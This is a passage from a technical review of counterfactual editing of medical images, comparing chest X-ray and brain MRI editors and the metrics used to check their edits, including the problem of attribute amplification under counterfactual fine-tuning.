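In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion to chest X-rays using the CheXpert collection. CheXpert has labels rather than captions, so they wrote a template that lists the positive labels, such as "Chest X-ray showing Pleural Effusion, Cardiomegaly" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). They retrained only the denoising network and left the autoencoder and text encoder unchanged. The resulting model edits images at 512 × 512 pixels, twice the width and height of an earlier text-guided editor's images.

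The program also compares the change in the encoded image with the change in the encoded prompt, and discards the edit if the two point in sufficiently different directions (a cosine similarity below 0.1).

Kumar and colleagues compared PRISM with GANterfactual, an editor that uses a classifier to guide a GAN, for removing medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. PRISM changed the images less, with an average pixel difference of 0.031 against 0.091, and shifted a classifier's output more, by 0.845 against 0.781. The comparison is only approximate because the two methods worked at different resolutions and were evaluated with different classifiers.

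When PRISM's edits were added to a diagnostic classifier's training images, its accuracy on real test images rose from 80% to 88% for effusion and from 87% to 90% for an enlarged heart.

PRISM can also rebuild a scan without editing it, and a classifier gave nearly the same outputs for the rebuilt scans as for the originals. However, the small lettering in the corners of the X-rays came out garbled. In one difficult edit, the model removed a group of tubes but drew the anatomy behind them incorrectly.

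### Confining the edit to a region

*InstructX2X* (Min, You and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that edits a chest X-ray according to an instruction to add a finding, remove it or change its severity. The model restricts the edit to the part of the chest where the disease would appear.

To find the region to edit, the program adds noise to the encoded X-ray and estimates that noise twice, with the instruction and without it. The places where the two estimates differ most form a relevance map. The program multiplies this map by a mask for the disease, which it builds from boxes that radiologists drew around the same finding in other patients' X-rays. Wherever the product, called the guidance map, falls below 0.1, the program keeps the original image throughout the denoising. Masks exist for eight findings, and for any other finding the mask covers the whole image.

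The training data were 11,703 pairs of X-rays, each pair showing one patient at two times. The instructions were derived from an expert-checked set of questions and answers about the differences between the paired X-rays. On 1,933 test cases, Min and colleagues used separate models to predict disease, race and age from each edited image. The disease and race scores are AUCs, and the age score is the correlation between predicted and recorded age, times 100.

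| | Disease | Race | Age | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real later X-rays | 84.2 | 99.6 | 88.6 | 90.8 |
| InstructX2X | 80.8 | 98.8 | 83.9 | 88.0 |
| BiomedJourney | 80.4 | 83.2 | 69.0 | 81.5 |
| RadEdit | 83.3 | 81.8 | 46.6 | 80.8 |

InstructX2X preserved patients' apparent race and age much better than BiomedJourney, an earlier instruction-based editor, or RadEdit, which uses masks. It was slightly worse than RadEdit at showing the right disease. Two radiologists rated 40 of its edits, giving average scores of 3.59 out of 5 for the quality of the changes and 3.45 for how well the guidance map explained them.

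Limiting the edited region helped less than the design suggests. In the 2025 experiments, it raised the combined score from 84.7 to 88.0. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) enlarged the training set to 19,204 pairs and added the location and severity of findings to the instructions. With these changes, limiting the region raised the score only from 88.9 to 89.4. The model had probably already learned from the better data to leave the rest of the chest unchanged.

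Min and colleagues present the guidance map as an explanation built into the model. The map shows where the program allowed changes, but the mask confines it to the expected area, so a map for effusion will lie over the usual site of effusions even if the model was responding to something else. Multiplying the map by the mask hides any relevance outside the mask, where evidence of a shortcut might appear.

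Afaq and Raza ran these editors on the same 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings. They counted an edit as valid if it made the requested change, altered no other finding or device, and had no serious flaws.

| | Made the requested change | Changed something else | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 93.2% | 9.0% | 78.3% |
| InstructX2X | 92.8% | 8.0% | 79.1% |
| RadEdit | 92.0% | 7.0% | 82.7% |
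| Afaq and Raza | 97.4% | 0.8% | 93.5% |

PRISM and InstructX2X scored almost the same, although only InstructX2X confines its edits. Afaq and Raza's own editor had a large lead, but this calls for some caution because they trained it on MIMIC-CXR, the collection that supplied the test images, whereas PRISM was trained on CheXpert. They also trained their editor to score well on an automatic evaluator of findings. Two readers who did not know which method had made each image found a similar gap in a sample of 240 requests (93.3% valid against 82.1% for RadEdit), but they did not assess PRISM or InstructX2X.

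### Learning from successive scans

InstructX2X follows an approach that *BiomedJourney* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Hospitals often X-ray a patient repeatedly, which provides real before-and-after images of the same chest. Gu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write a description of how each patient's disease had progressed, then trained an image editor to use the description to turn the first X-ray into the second.

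*Towards Interpretable Counterfactual Generation via Multimodal Autoregression* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used similar data for ProgEmu, which also writes an explanation of what it changed. The researchers collected 11,439 pairs of X-rays, each taken at most 100 days apart, from 7,388 patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. GPT-4 used the two radiology reports for each pair to write a prompt describing the progression and a text describing the visible differences.

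ProgEmu edits X-rays by repeatedly predicting the next token, as a language model does with words, rather than by diffusion. It first converts each X-ray into 4,096 tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary of image pieces. It produces the edited X-ray before the explanation.

On 760 test cases, ProgEmu's images resembled real X-rays more closely than BiomedJourney's, scoring 29.2 against 36.6 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better). Ma and colleagues also used a classifier to identify disease findings in each edited image, and compared them with the report on the patient's real second X-ray. BiomedJourney had the higher AUC (83.9% against 79.2%), but ProgEmu had the higher F1 score (0.89 against 0.84), which balances missed findings against false ones.

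Ma and colleagues argue that generating the text after the image ensures a causal link between the two. This order of computation lets the text depend on the image, but it doesn't show what causes changes in a patient's chest. Splitting the work between two separate networks even produced explanations that scored higher on two of three measures of overlap with GPT-4's texts.

A model can learn from pairs of scans what the same chest looks like with more or less disease, which it cannot learn from captions alone. The pairs are weaker evidence about causes, because the patient may also have received treatment or lost weight between the two X-rays, or taken a shallower breath for the second. If doctors usually drain a large effusion through a tube, a model may learn to add a tube when it removes the fluid. Developers try to reduce such differences. Afaq and Raza, for example, matched the view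 in each pair and excluded pairs in which the report mentioned a new device or an unrelated finding. They acknowledge that this cannot rule out unrecorded changes, and that such pairs do not identify causal outcomes for a patient.

The second X-ray was also taken later, so a model's perfect reproduction of it would be a good forecast rather than a counterfactual. Patients who have two X-rays within 100 days are probably sicker than most, and the changes in their lungs may not be typical.

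### Why a prompt is not an intervention

Changing the prompt from "severe pleural effusion" to "no finding" makes the model generate an X-ray like those captioned "no finding". This relies on association, the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, so the edit also brings in other features that tend to accompany a normal X-ray, such as a younger patient, a standing view and a chest without tubes. Starting from the patient's own scan limits how far the image can drift, but the model cannot distinguish the consequences of the effusion from these other differences.

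Captions can also leave out important variables. PRISM's training captions don't mention age, sex or view, so a prompt to hold these constant would use terms the model wasn't trained on. When Kumar and colleagues prompted it to remove the devices from one X-ray, the patient looked more female in the edited image.

When PRISM edited out an enlarged heart, it also removed the patient's pacemaker, although it left other devices in place. When it edited out an effusion in a patient with both conditions, the pacemaker stayed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model associates pacemakers specifically with enlarged hearts. However, its co-developer Mohammad Havaei writes in the public announcement, also titled *PRISM*, that the model ignores spurious correlations.

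Removing the pacemaker might be correct. If heart disease led doctors to implant it, the patient would not have had one without the disease. A causal graph would represent this with an arrow from heart disease to pacemaker, which would also imply that removing the pacemaker leaves the heart enlarged. The captions show only that the two occur together, not which causes the other, so a user who wants to change only the heart has no causal link to remove.

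Xing and colleagues measured how much a text-prompted edit changes features it should preserve. They used SDXL, a later model from the Stable Diffusion family, to add or remove an effusion using text alone. Attribute predictors detected the requested effusion status in 78% of the edited images, but the patient's original sex in only 68% and the original view in 75%. Their age estimates were off by 15 years on average, compared with about 5 years on real X-rays. SDXL is a general image model, which may explain part of these errors. RadEdit, which is specialized for X-rays and used a mask to confine its edit, preserved sex in 97% of images.

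Someone has to supply the mask, and it doesn't help with attributes such as age or view, which affect the whole image. Even editing an effusion may require changes outside the effusion's area, since a large one can push the heart towards the other side of the chest.

### RadCF

Xing and colleagues keep what a pretrained generator has learned about X-rays but replace the prompt with explicit attributes. They call this procedure specialisation and the resulting model RadCF.

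RadCF uses flow matching in the latent space of an autoencoder. Training draws a straight line between the latent z₀ of a real X-ray and a random noise pattern z₁:

z_t = (1 − t) × z₀ + t × z₁

A network learns to predict the velocity along this line, z₁ − z₀, from the point z_t, the time t and the patient's attributes. Abduction and prediction then work as in De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' flow, but on the latent instead of the pixels. The inputs still include the attributes that should stay the same (age, sex and view), so the model is explicitly instructed to keep them.

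Specialisation deals with three mismatches between the pretrained model and the new task. If the model has no inputs for the attributes, the researchers add those inputs and train small corrections to the model's weights. If the new hospital's images look different, they also retrain the autoencoder. If the model expects text, they feed in the attributes in place of the encoded prompt. After they converted RadEdit this way, it no longer needed a mask to edit effusion. Its edits produced the requested effusion status in 68% of images, against 57% for the original RadEdit, and preserved the patient's sex in 98%.

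They used three collections, which differ widely in their patients:

| | CheXpert | NIH-14 | BRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | Brazil |
| Images | 223,414 | 112,104 | 14,636 |
| Patients | 64,540 | 30,802 | 11,530 |
| Mean age | 60 | 47 | 46 |
| With effusion | 44% | 12% | 5% |
| Use | First training | Adaptation and main tests | Adding a new attribute |

Specialising a model already trained on CheXpert took much less NIH-14 data than training one from scratch. With only 5% of the NIH-14 training images, the specialised model changed the view in 99% of test images, against 68% for the model trained from scratch. With all the images, the model trained from scratch was somewhat better at changing effusion (63% against 56%), but the specialised model was better at undoing its own edits.

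On BRAX, Xing and colleagues added the presence of a medical device as an attribute, and edits to it succeeded in 73% of images. Effusion edits succeeded in only 51%. Few patients in BRAX have an effusion, and the predictor that judged those edits was unreliable on one of the two views.

The main comparison covers four kinds of model on NIH-14. The table shows how often an attribute predictor's output matched the requested value after each edit or, for age, the average error in years.

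| | HVAE | Diffusion | Pixel flow | RadCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | 97.6% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Effusion | 99.1% | 33.8% | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| Sex | 98.1% | 74.3% | 81.8% | 96.4% |
| Age | 22.5 years | 15.5 years | 15.2 years | 9.4 years |

RadCF's images were also the most realistic for all four edits. The pixel flow from De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues was better at reproducing a scan when nothing changed and at undoing an edit. The results support Xing and colleagues' claim that RadCF has the best overall balance, but it did not edit effusions reliably, since a third of those edits failed.

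The HVAE's 99% success rate for effusion looks far better, but it reflects counterfactual fine-tuning with classifiers similar to those used to evaluate it. The higher rate also came with poorer preservation of sex. After the HVAE's effusion edits, the predictor identified the original sex in only 77% of images, against 97% for RadCF. When Xing and colleagues evaluated the effusion edits with six independently trained classifiers, success fell to between 63% and 77% for the HVAE and to between 32% and 47% for RadCF. The methods ranked in almost the same order with every classifier, but a single success rate reflects the classifier as much as the editing model.

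RadCF's abduction is incomplete as well. In a version with a fixed autoencoder, a simple classifier could still recover the view (AUC 97%) and the patient's sex (AUC 76%) from the inferred noise, which should contain no trace of either. Hidden common causes, such as how ill the patient was, are also possible. Xing and colleagues therefore describe the edits as counterfactuals relative to the fitted model, with no guarantee that they match what would have happened to the patient.

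Such edits can still be useful for testing a classifier, because they only need to change the suspected shortcut and little else. Xing and colleagues tested effusion classifiers trained on artificially biased data, and changing the view altered up to 47% of the predictions. The bias ran opposite to the usual clinical pattern. At its strongest, 81% of the standing views in the training data showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the others. Ordinary disturbances, such as flipping the image or shifting its colours, did not alter more predictions as the bias grew, so the classifiers were responding specifically to the view.

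In a second experiment, the researchers added edited copies with the opposite view to the training data. Changing the view altered 59% of the predictions of a classifier trained on the most biased data, and 12% after retraining with the edits. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and effusion instead reduced the figure only to 47%. The AUC on real test images rose only from 70% to 71%, probably because those images contained the same bias.

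Xing and colleagues made the training edits and the test edits with different versions of RadCF, to avoid giving a classifier a high score just for adapting to one generator. But both versions have the same design and were trained on NIH-14, so they may share flaws that a classifier could learn to ignore. X-rays taken of the same patients in both views would be a more independent test.

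## How an edit can be checked

Without a true counterfactual to compare with, researchers test an edited scan for properties that a correct edit should have. These tests give weaker evidence than a direct comparison would, because an edit can pass several of them and still be badly wrong.

### Three rules from causal theory

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, took their tests from the mathematics of structural causal models. Counterfactuals obey three rules in every such model, and earlier proofs had established that these rules are sufficient as well as necessary. Write f for the editing model, x for the factual image, a for its attributes and a* for the requested attributes. The rules are then:

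- composition: f(x, a, a) = x
- reversibility: f(f(x, a, a*), a*, a) = x
- effectiveness: attributes of f(x, a, a*) = a*

Composition means that a request to change nothing returns the same scan. Researchers measure it as the distance between the scan and the model's output, often after feeding the output back in several times, which makes small distortions easier to see. Reversibility means that undoing an edit restores the original, and researchers also measure it as a distance. Effectiveness means that the edited image shows the attribute value the user asked for. Researchers usually measure it with an attribute predictor, a separate model trained on real scans to identify the attribute in an image, which Monteiro and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle.

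The measures were tested on images of handwritten digits in random colours, with two deliberately useless models included. One returns the original image whatever the request. The other ignores the original and draws a new digit with the requested attributes. The table compares both with an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) on requests to change the digit.

| | Composition error | Reversibility error | Shows the requested digit |
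|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| Ordinary VAE | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |

The model that changes nothing gets a perfect score on two of the three measures. Its 10.5% on the third probably comes from requests that asked for the digit already there. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same objection, and concludes that the measures can't show which of two models is better unless one of them scores better on all three. After ten requests to change nothing, the ordinary VAE's error had risen to 17.4, so the image was almost as far from the original as a digit drawn from scratch.

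A developer can often improve one property of a model's edits by letting another get worse. Monteiro and colleagues edited photographs of faces with a hierarchical VAE that has 42 layers of codes. When they inferred all 42 layers from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the score for whether a smile was present or absent as requested was 0.85. When they inferred only 8 and let the model generate the rest, the smile score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9. A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore make a poor model look good.

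Reversibility is also an imperfect check because some correct edits can't be reversed. Suppose a model removes the effusion from the 60-year-old woman's X-ray and then has to put it back. For the second edit, it receives only the clear X-ray and the request "effusion", and a correct clear X-ray would probably not show whether she had 200 mL of fluid or a litre. A model that restores exactly the right amount may have left traces of the fluid in the edited image. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, left reversibility out of their comparison because not every edit can be undone.

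Composition is hard to test in text-guided diffusion models. Guidance exaggerates the effect of a new prompt, and a request to change nothing has no new prompt. If the developers turn guidance off for the test, they are testing a different procedure from the one that makes the edits. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) calls composition ill-defined in this setting and reports only effectiveness and reversibility.

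### Realism and minimality

Melistas and colleagues added two properties that don't follow from the three rules. Realism means that the edited images look like real ones, and minimality means that an edit changes only what it has to.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on everyday photographs converts every real and every edited image into a list of features. FID then compares the two collections by their means m and covariances C:

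FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real scans, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in edited ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't measure whether an edit is right for an individual patient. If the edited X-rays were shuffled among the patients, the FID would stay the same. A perfect score is also the wrong target for many edits, because a set of X-rays should differ from the originals after a model has correctly removed every effusion.

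The simplest measure of minimality is the distance between the edited and factual images, and a model that changes nothing gets a perfect score on that too. Melistas and colleagues use a measure designed to avoid this, counterfactual latent divergence (CLD):

CLD = log(w₁ × e^P₁ + w₂ × e^P₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, and a separate autoencoder supplies the distances between images. P₁ is the share of real images with the requested attribute value that are at least as close to the factual image as the edit, and it is high when the edit has changed too much. P₂ is the share of real images with the original value that are at least as far from the factual image as the edit, and it is high when the edit has changed too little. A lower CLD is better. With both weights at one half, a model that changes nothing has P₁ = 0 and P₂ = 1, which gives a CLD of 0.62. An edit with P₁ = P₂ = 0.2 would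 have a CLD of 0.2.

CLD suits handwritten digits better than patients' images. Correctly removing a small effusion should leave the woman's X-ray much closer to her own original than to any other patient's, so P₂ is close to 1, just as it is for a model that does nothing. Stanley and colleagues also object that distance-based measures don't account for the true extent or direction of the requested change, and so often give better scores to edits that change very little.

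Melistas and colleagues compared three kinds of model on slices of ADNI brain MRI. Lower is better in every row.

| | VAE | HVAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, pixel error after 1 pass | 18.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
| Composition, pixel error after 10 passes | 30.3 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
| Composition, perceptual distance after 1 pass | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Error in ventricle volume after changing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
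| Realism (FID) | 278 | 75 | 114 |
| Minimality (CLD) | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.353 |

The HVAE scores best on every measure, but how the other two models rank depends on the measure. The VAE blurred the brain but kept its structure, while the GAN produced sharp images that distorted the grey and white matter. The GAN scores better than the VAE on FID and on perceptual distance, which compares features from an image-recognition network. But for a clinician or a researcher measuring brain volumes, the GAN's distortion would usually be the worse fault. The three models' CLD scores are nearly the same.

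### When the attribute predictor is wrong

A model that leaves the image unchanged can satisfy every property except effectiveness, so the evaluation depends heavily on the attribute predictor. Researchers also use predictors to check attributes that should have stayed the same, such as the patient's sex after an effusion edit. Software can measure the volume of each brain region directly, and *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) found that regions that were meant to stay the same often had larger errors than the region being edited.

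Some predictors are not very accurate, and the final score does not distinguish a failed edit from one the predictor misread. Xing and colleagues trained their predictors on real NIH-14 X-rays and tested them on others. The AUC was 100% for view and 99.5% for sex, but for effusion it was 86% on standing views and 81% on the rest. On BRAX, the effusion predictor for front-to-back views reached only 66%. In *Imagining Alternatives* (2025), which edits three-dimensional brain MRI, the predictor was right on 96.5% of real scans when judging the amount of multiple sclerosis damage, but on only 83.3% when separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition.

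Shortcut learning is a more serious problem because it can make a bad edit look good. An effusion predictor that relies on the X-ray view will accept an edit that changes only the view, and it may reject one that removes the fluid and correctly keeps the view. The editing model was often trained on the same biased X-rays, so both models can make the same mistake and their outputs can agree perfectly.

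Monteiro and colleagues used images of coloured digits to measure how much a correlation in the training data harms predictors. They made each digit's colour depend mostly on which digit it was, with random colours for 1% of the images. Predictors trained on these images recognised 90.7% of digits in an unbiased test set, compared with 99.2% for predictors trained on unbiased images. The average error in colour rose from 1.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Resampling the training images so that digit and colour were independent improved the results to 96.7% and 4.1 points. Resampling only works if every combination of attributes appears in the data at least occasionally, such as standing patients with large effusions. Xing and colleagues dealt with the same problem by training a separate effusion predictor for each view, so that neither could use the view to predict effusion.

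The biased predictors still ranked the digit-editing models in nearly the same order, much as the six classifiers did for Xing and colleagues' effusion edits. But Xing and colleagues could compare six classifiers only for effusion, and had to assume that the rankings also hold for view, sex and age.

Counterfactual fine-tuning carries another risk, because the editing model can learn whatever pattern gets the desired output from the predictor that guides it. Melistas and colleagues used different classifiers for fine-tuning and evaluation to make the comparison fairer. This guards against flaws peculiar to one classifier, but two classifiers trained on the same scans may well share a shortcut.

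### A simulated study with known answers

The alternative is to edit images for which the true counterfactual is known. Researchers have long done this with handwritten digits, where they write the rules that generate the data. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) notes that such a precise check is impossible on CheXpert, because nobody knows the true causal effects behind the X-rays. As a middle course between digits and real scans, Stanley and colleagues simulated brain MRI.

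The simulator SimBA creates brain images by deforming a template brain. A deformation of the whole brain gives each simulated subject an individual anatomy. A local deformation in the left insular cortex, a fold deep in the side of the brain, separates the subjects into two classes, much as a disease might. A second local deformation, in the right postcentral gyrus (a ridge that processes touch), is the attribute to edit. SimBA can draw the same subject with and without this second deformation while keeping everything else the same.

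Stanley and colleagues made such pairs for 2,002 subjects and took one slice of 192 × 192 pixels from each brain. They used half the subjects for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. They trained two causal models, the HVAE of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues and MACAW, a normalising flow that omits connections between variables that the causal graph does not link. Each model then had to add the deformation to test images that lacked it.

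To score the results, the researchers introduced a measure called triangulation of effectiveness and amplification (TEA). It treats an image as a long list of pixel values, so that the difference between two images is a vector. Let z be the true change, from the image without the deformation to the image with it, and let z̃ be the change that the model made. Then

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²)

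Effectiveness, E, is the size of the model's change in the right direction, as a fraction of the true change. Amplification, A, is the size of the model's change perpendicular to the true change. For example, if an image has two pixels, the true change is (10, 0) and the model's change is (9, 2), then E = (9 × 10 + 2 × 0) / 100 = 0.9. The squared length of the model's change is 81 + 4 = 85, of which 81 is in the right direction, so A = √(85 − 81) = 2. The model made 90% of the requested change and also altered a pixel that should have stayed the same. A perfect edit has E = 1 and A = 0. A model that does nothing has E = 0 and A = 0, so it no longer scores like a good model.

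Most of the HVAE's edits had an effectiveness near 1. MACAW's edits varied more in effectiveness and had more amplification. In one example, MACAW added the deformation but also changed other parts of the image throughout the brain (E = 0.895, A = 2.24), while the HVAE added the deformation and little else except one faulty pixel (E = 0.994, A = 1.31). The overall distance from the true image was 203 for MACAW and 86 for the HVAE.

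The researchers also trained a standard attribute predictor to detect the deformation. It detected the deformation in 100% of the true counterfactuals, 98.0% of MACAW's edits and 83.9% of the HVAE's. Anyone relying on the predictor would have chosen MACAW, although its edits were further from the true counterfactuals than the HVAE's. The predictor detected the deformation with high confidence in MACAW's edits even when amplification was fairly high, and missed it in some HVAE edits whose effectiveness was close to 1.

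The study doesn't establish why. The HVAE may leave faint artefacts that a person would ignore but that disturb a network trained only on clean images. The predictor's perfect score on the true counterfactuals did not reveal the problem. This undermines a common argument, which *Imagining Alternatives* also makes, that if a predictor is accurate on real scans, a drop in its accuracy on edited ones must come from bad edits.

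MACAW's amplification was higher for subjects whose anatomy was far from average, and the HVAE's least effective edits also tended to involve such subjects. If the same holds for real scans, an average score will overstate how well the edits work for patients with unusual anatomy.

In TEA, a high amplification score (A) can mean that an edit is incomplete as well as that it made unwanted changes. Suppose the true change brightens ten pixels by 10 each, and a model brightens nine of them by 10 and misses the last. Effectiveness is 0.9, but amplification is 9.5, although the model added nothing that it shouldn't have. Brightening all ten pixels by 9 gives the same effectiveness and an amplification of zero. Only a map of the errors can distinguish an incomplete edit from an unwanted one, and such a map can be made here because the true image is available.

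The larger limits come from the simulation. Both deformations are small and local, whereas ageing and Alzheimer's disease change tissue across much of the brain, and an effusion changes brightness as well as shape. The edited deformation was independent of the other, so the study didn't test whether a model can separate attributes that usually occur together, which is the main difficulty with hospital data. Stanley and colleagues present the method as a tool for finding faults during development and caution that a model may perform differently on other kinds of image. A model may edit these slices correctly and still fail on patients' scans, although one that fails on the slices is unlikely to be reliable on patients.

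### Real scans as a substitute

This test can also use real anatomy with artificial disease. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) adds artificial disease to healthy brain MRI and has the model remove it, so the original scan is the right answer. The researchers run the same segmentation software on the original and edited scans to test whether the edited brain still has that person's anatomy. But a real tumour or stroke can also swell or shrink the tissue around it, and a model that only has to fill in an artificial lesion may never have to correct for that. For real strokes, the researchers could check only whether the edit removed the damaged tissue.

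An edit that simulates ageing can be checked against a later scan of the same person. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) edited each person's first brain MRI to match their age at each later visit, then compared ventricle volume in the edited and real scans. The test group had 23 older adults from ADNI, 7 young people with at least five visits and 41 people with HIV with two visits each. The average correlation between edited and real volumes was 0.59, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for two earlier models.

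That correlation is less informative than it looks because the researchers calculated it separately for each person. With only two scans, a correlation can only be +1 or −1, depending on whether the predicted volume changed in the right direction. Ventricles grow with age in nearly everyone, so a model can get the direction right without using any information about the patient. The error in the predicted volumes is a better test, and the new model also had a significantly lower error than the other two. A stricter test would compare it with a simple rule that enlarges everyone's ventricles at the average rate for their age. The ventricles are also among the easiest structures to get right, since their growth is visible to the naked eye.

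As with successive X-rays, the later scan also reflects anything else that changed between the two scans, perhaps even the scanner. A model that correctly changes only age should therefore not reproduce all of the real difference.

The substitute works best when the edited attribute is the scanner. Some studies scan the same volunteers at several hospitals, and Stanley and colleagues suggest using these "travelling subjects" with TEA. If the visits are close together, a volunteer's brain will have barely changed, so the scan from the second hospital is very nearly the true counterfactual for do(scanner).

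### What expert ratings leave out

Researchers often test whether experts can tell generated scans from real ones. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* reports such a test with three experts who had each read MRI scans for more than 20 years. They labelled 50 real and 50 synthetic brain scans and were right 46% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. The same experts had been right 71% of the time with an earlier model's images.

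The model generated all 50 synthetic scans from random noise, without a patient's scan or a requested edit, so the result doesn't show whether its counterfactuals are correct. For each real scan, the researchers also chose the most similar image the model had produced, which favored the model because it would tend to leave out the worst failures.

Even if experts had rated edits and failed to spot them, that would show only that the images look real. An unchanged scan or another patient's scan would also pass. To judge an edit, a reader needs to see it beside the factual image, know what the user requested, and look for other changes. The two readers in Afaq and Raza's study did roughly this for chest X-rays. But readers can't check features that are invisible to them, such as the traces of race in an X-ray or the lung tissue behind an effusion.

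Researchers could partly check how a model fills in lung hidden by an effusion if the patient also had a CT scan on the same day, like the patients in Schiller and colleagues' study. They could remove the effusion from the X-ray and compare the lung the model draws with the CT.

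## When an edit changes more than was asked

A model can make the requested change and also alter other things about the patient. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues described one such fault in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024). When a model was asked to change only the patient's sex, it could also make a healthy chest look healthier than in the original image, or a diseased chest look more diseased. They called this attribute amplification, because the edit strengthens an attribute that should have stayed the same, and traced it to the training step that developers use to make edits succeed.

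### Why the editor needs extra training

In ordinary training, the attributes given to an HVAE's decoder always match the scan, so the decoder can reconstruct the scan well while relying mostly on the codes z. The attributes and codes first conflict when someone requests an edit, and the decoder may then still rely on z and leave in place an effusion that the edit was meant to remove.

Xia and colleagues measured the problem on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using 62,336 images for training, 9,968 for validation and 30,535 for testing. Their attribute predictors, trained on real X-rays, identified effusion in real test images with an AUC of 94.2%. On images edited to add or remove an effusion, the AUC for the requested status was 70.6%. For race, the AUC fell from 93.8% on real images to 68.9% on images edited to change race.

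Counterfactual fine-tuning, which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this in three steps:

1. The program picks a random new value for an attribute and edits a training scan to match.
2. Attribute predictors, whose own training is finished, estimate the attributes of the edited image.
3. The program adjusts the image model to make the predictors more confident in the values that the attributes should now have.

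The quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σ log q(a* | edited image)

where q is the probability that a predictor gives to the intended value a*, and the sum runs over the attributes. Lowering this loss raises a guaranteed minimum on how much the edited image reveals about the request. A constraint stops the model from getting worse at representing real scans, but it puts no limit on how the edited ones may look.

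Fine-tuning worked well by the measure it was designed to improve. In the 2023 experiments, it raised the disease AUC after disease edits by 25.8 percentage points, to 98.2%, and reduced the error in apparent age after age edits from about 10 years to 6.6 years.

### How hard labels amplify an attribute

A patient's recorded disease status is a hard label, 1 for an effusion or 0 for none, while a predictor's score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In an example from Xia and colleagues, the predictor scores a patient with a mild effusion at 0.65. If an edit changes only the patient's race, the edited X-ray should also score about 0.65, because race has no effect on effusion in their causal graph.

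The loss, however, includes a term for disease. At a score of 0.65, this term is −log 0.65 = 0.43. The image model can reduce it to 0.05 by drawing the effusion clearly enough to score 0.95, and can reduce it further by moving the score closer to 1. For a healthy patient who scores 0.2, the same term rewards the model for moving the score towards 0. Training therefore pushes both patients' scores towards the extremes, even though the requested edit did not include a change in disease.

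On the test images, the disease AUC was 97.8% after sex edits, 3.6 points higher than on real X-rays. The race AUC was 3.5 points higher after disease edits.

The higher AUC after hard-label fine-tuning is a fault, although a higher AUC usually means a better result. An AUC of 94.2% means that if we pick one patient with an effusion and one without, the predictor ranks them wrongly 5.8% of the time. Some mistakes are expected because some effusions are small, some healthy chests look hazy and some labels are wrong. Changing the patients' sex adds no information about their fluid, so the predictor should still make about as many mistakes. After hard-label fine-tuning, it ranked only 2.2% of pairs wrongly. The extra information must have come from the recorded label, which the image model receives as an input and can draw into the picture. If software misread a radiologist's report and recorded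 an effusion in a woman with clear lungs, a sex edit could well add signs of fluid to her image.

In De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 experiments, fine-tuning also raised the race AUC after edits that should not affect race. It rose by 9.4 points (to 83.9%) after sex edits and by 4.1 points (to 79.3%) after disease edits. Some of that rise may only have restored signs of race that the edits had weakened before fine-tuning.

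### Soft labels

The remedy that Xia and colleagues propose is to change the target for the attributes that should stay the same. For each training scan, the program:

1. makes the edit and works out from the causal graph which attributes it should affect, namely the one it set and anything downstream of it;
2. uses the hard label as the target for those attributes;
3. runs the predictor on the factual image and uses its score, the soft label, as the target for all the others;
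4. adds up the losses and adjusts the image model.

For the patient with the mild effusion, the target during a race edit is now 0.65. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for such targets, is 0.647 for a score of 0.65 and 1.082 for a score of 0.95, so exaggerating the effusion increases the loss.

The table shows the AUC of the predictors for each kind of edit. An ideal edit would match the first row.

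| | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 93.8% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| do(race), no fine-tuning | 68.9% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| do(race), hard labels | 99.0% | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| do(race), soft labels | 98.7% | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| do(sex), no fine-tuning | 92.4% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| do(sex), hard labels | 97.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| do(sex), soft labels | 93.3% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| do(disease), no fine-tuning | 93.7% | 99.2% | 70.6% |
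| do(disease), hard labels | 97.3% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| do(disease), soft labels | 93.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% |

Soft labels reduced the rise in disease AUC after sex edits from 3.6 points to 0.3, and the rise in race AUC after disease edits from 3.5 points to 0.0. There was no amplification without fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the hard labels caused it.

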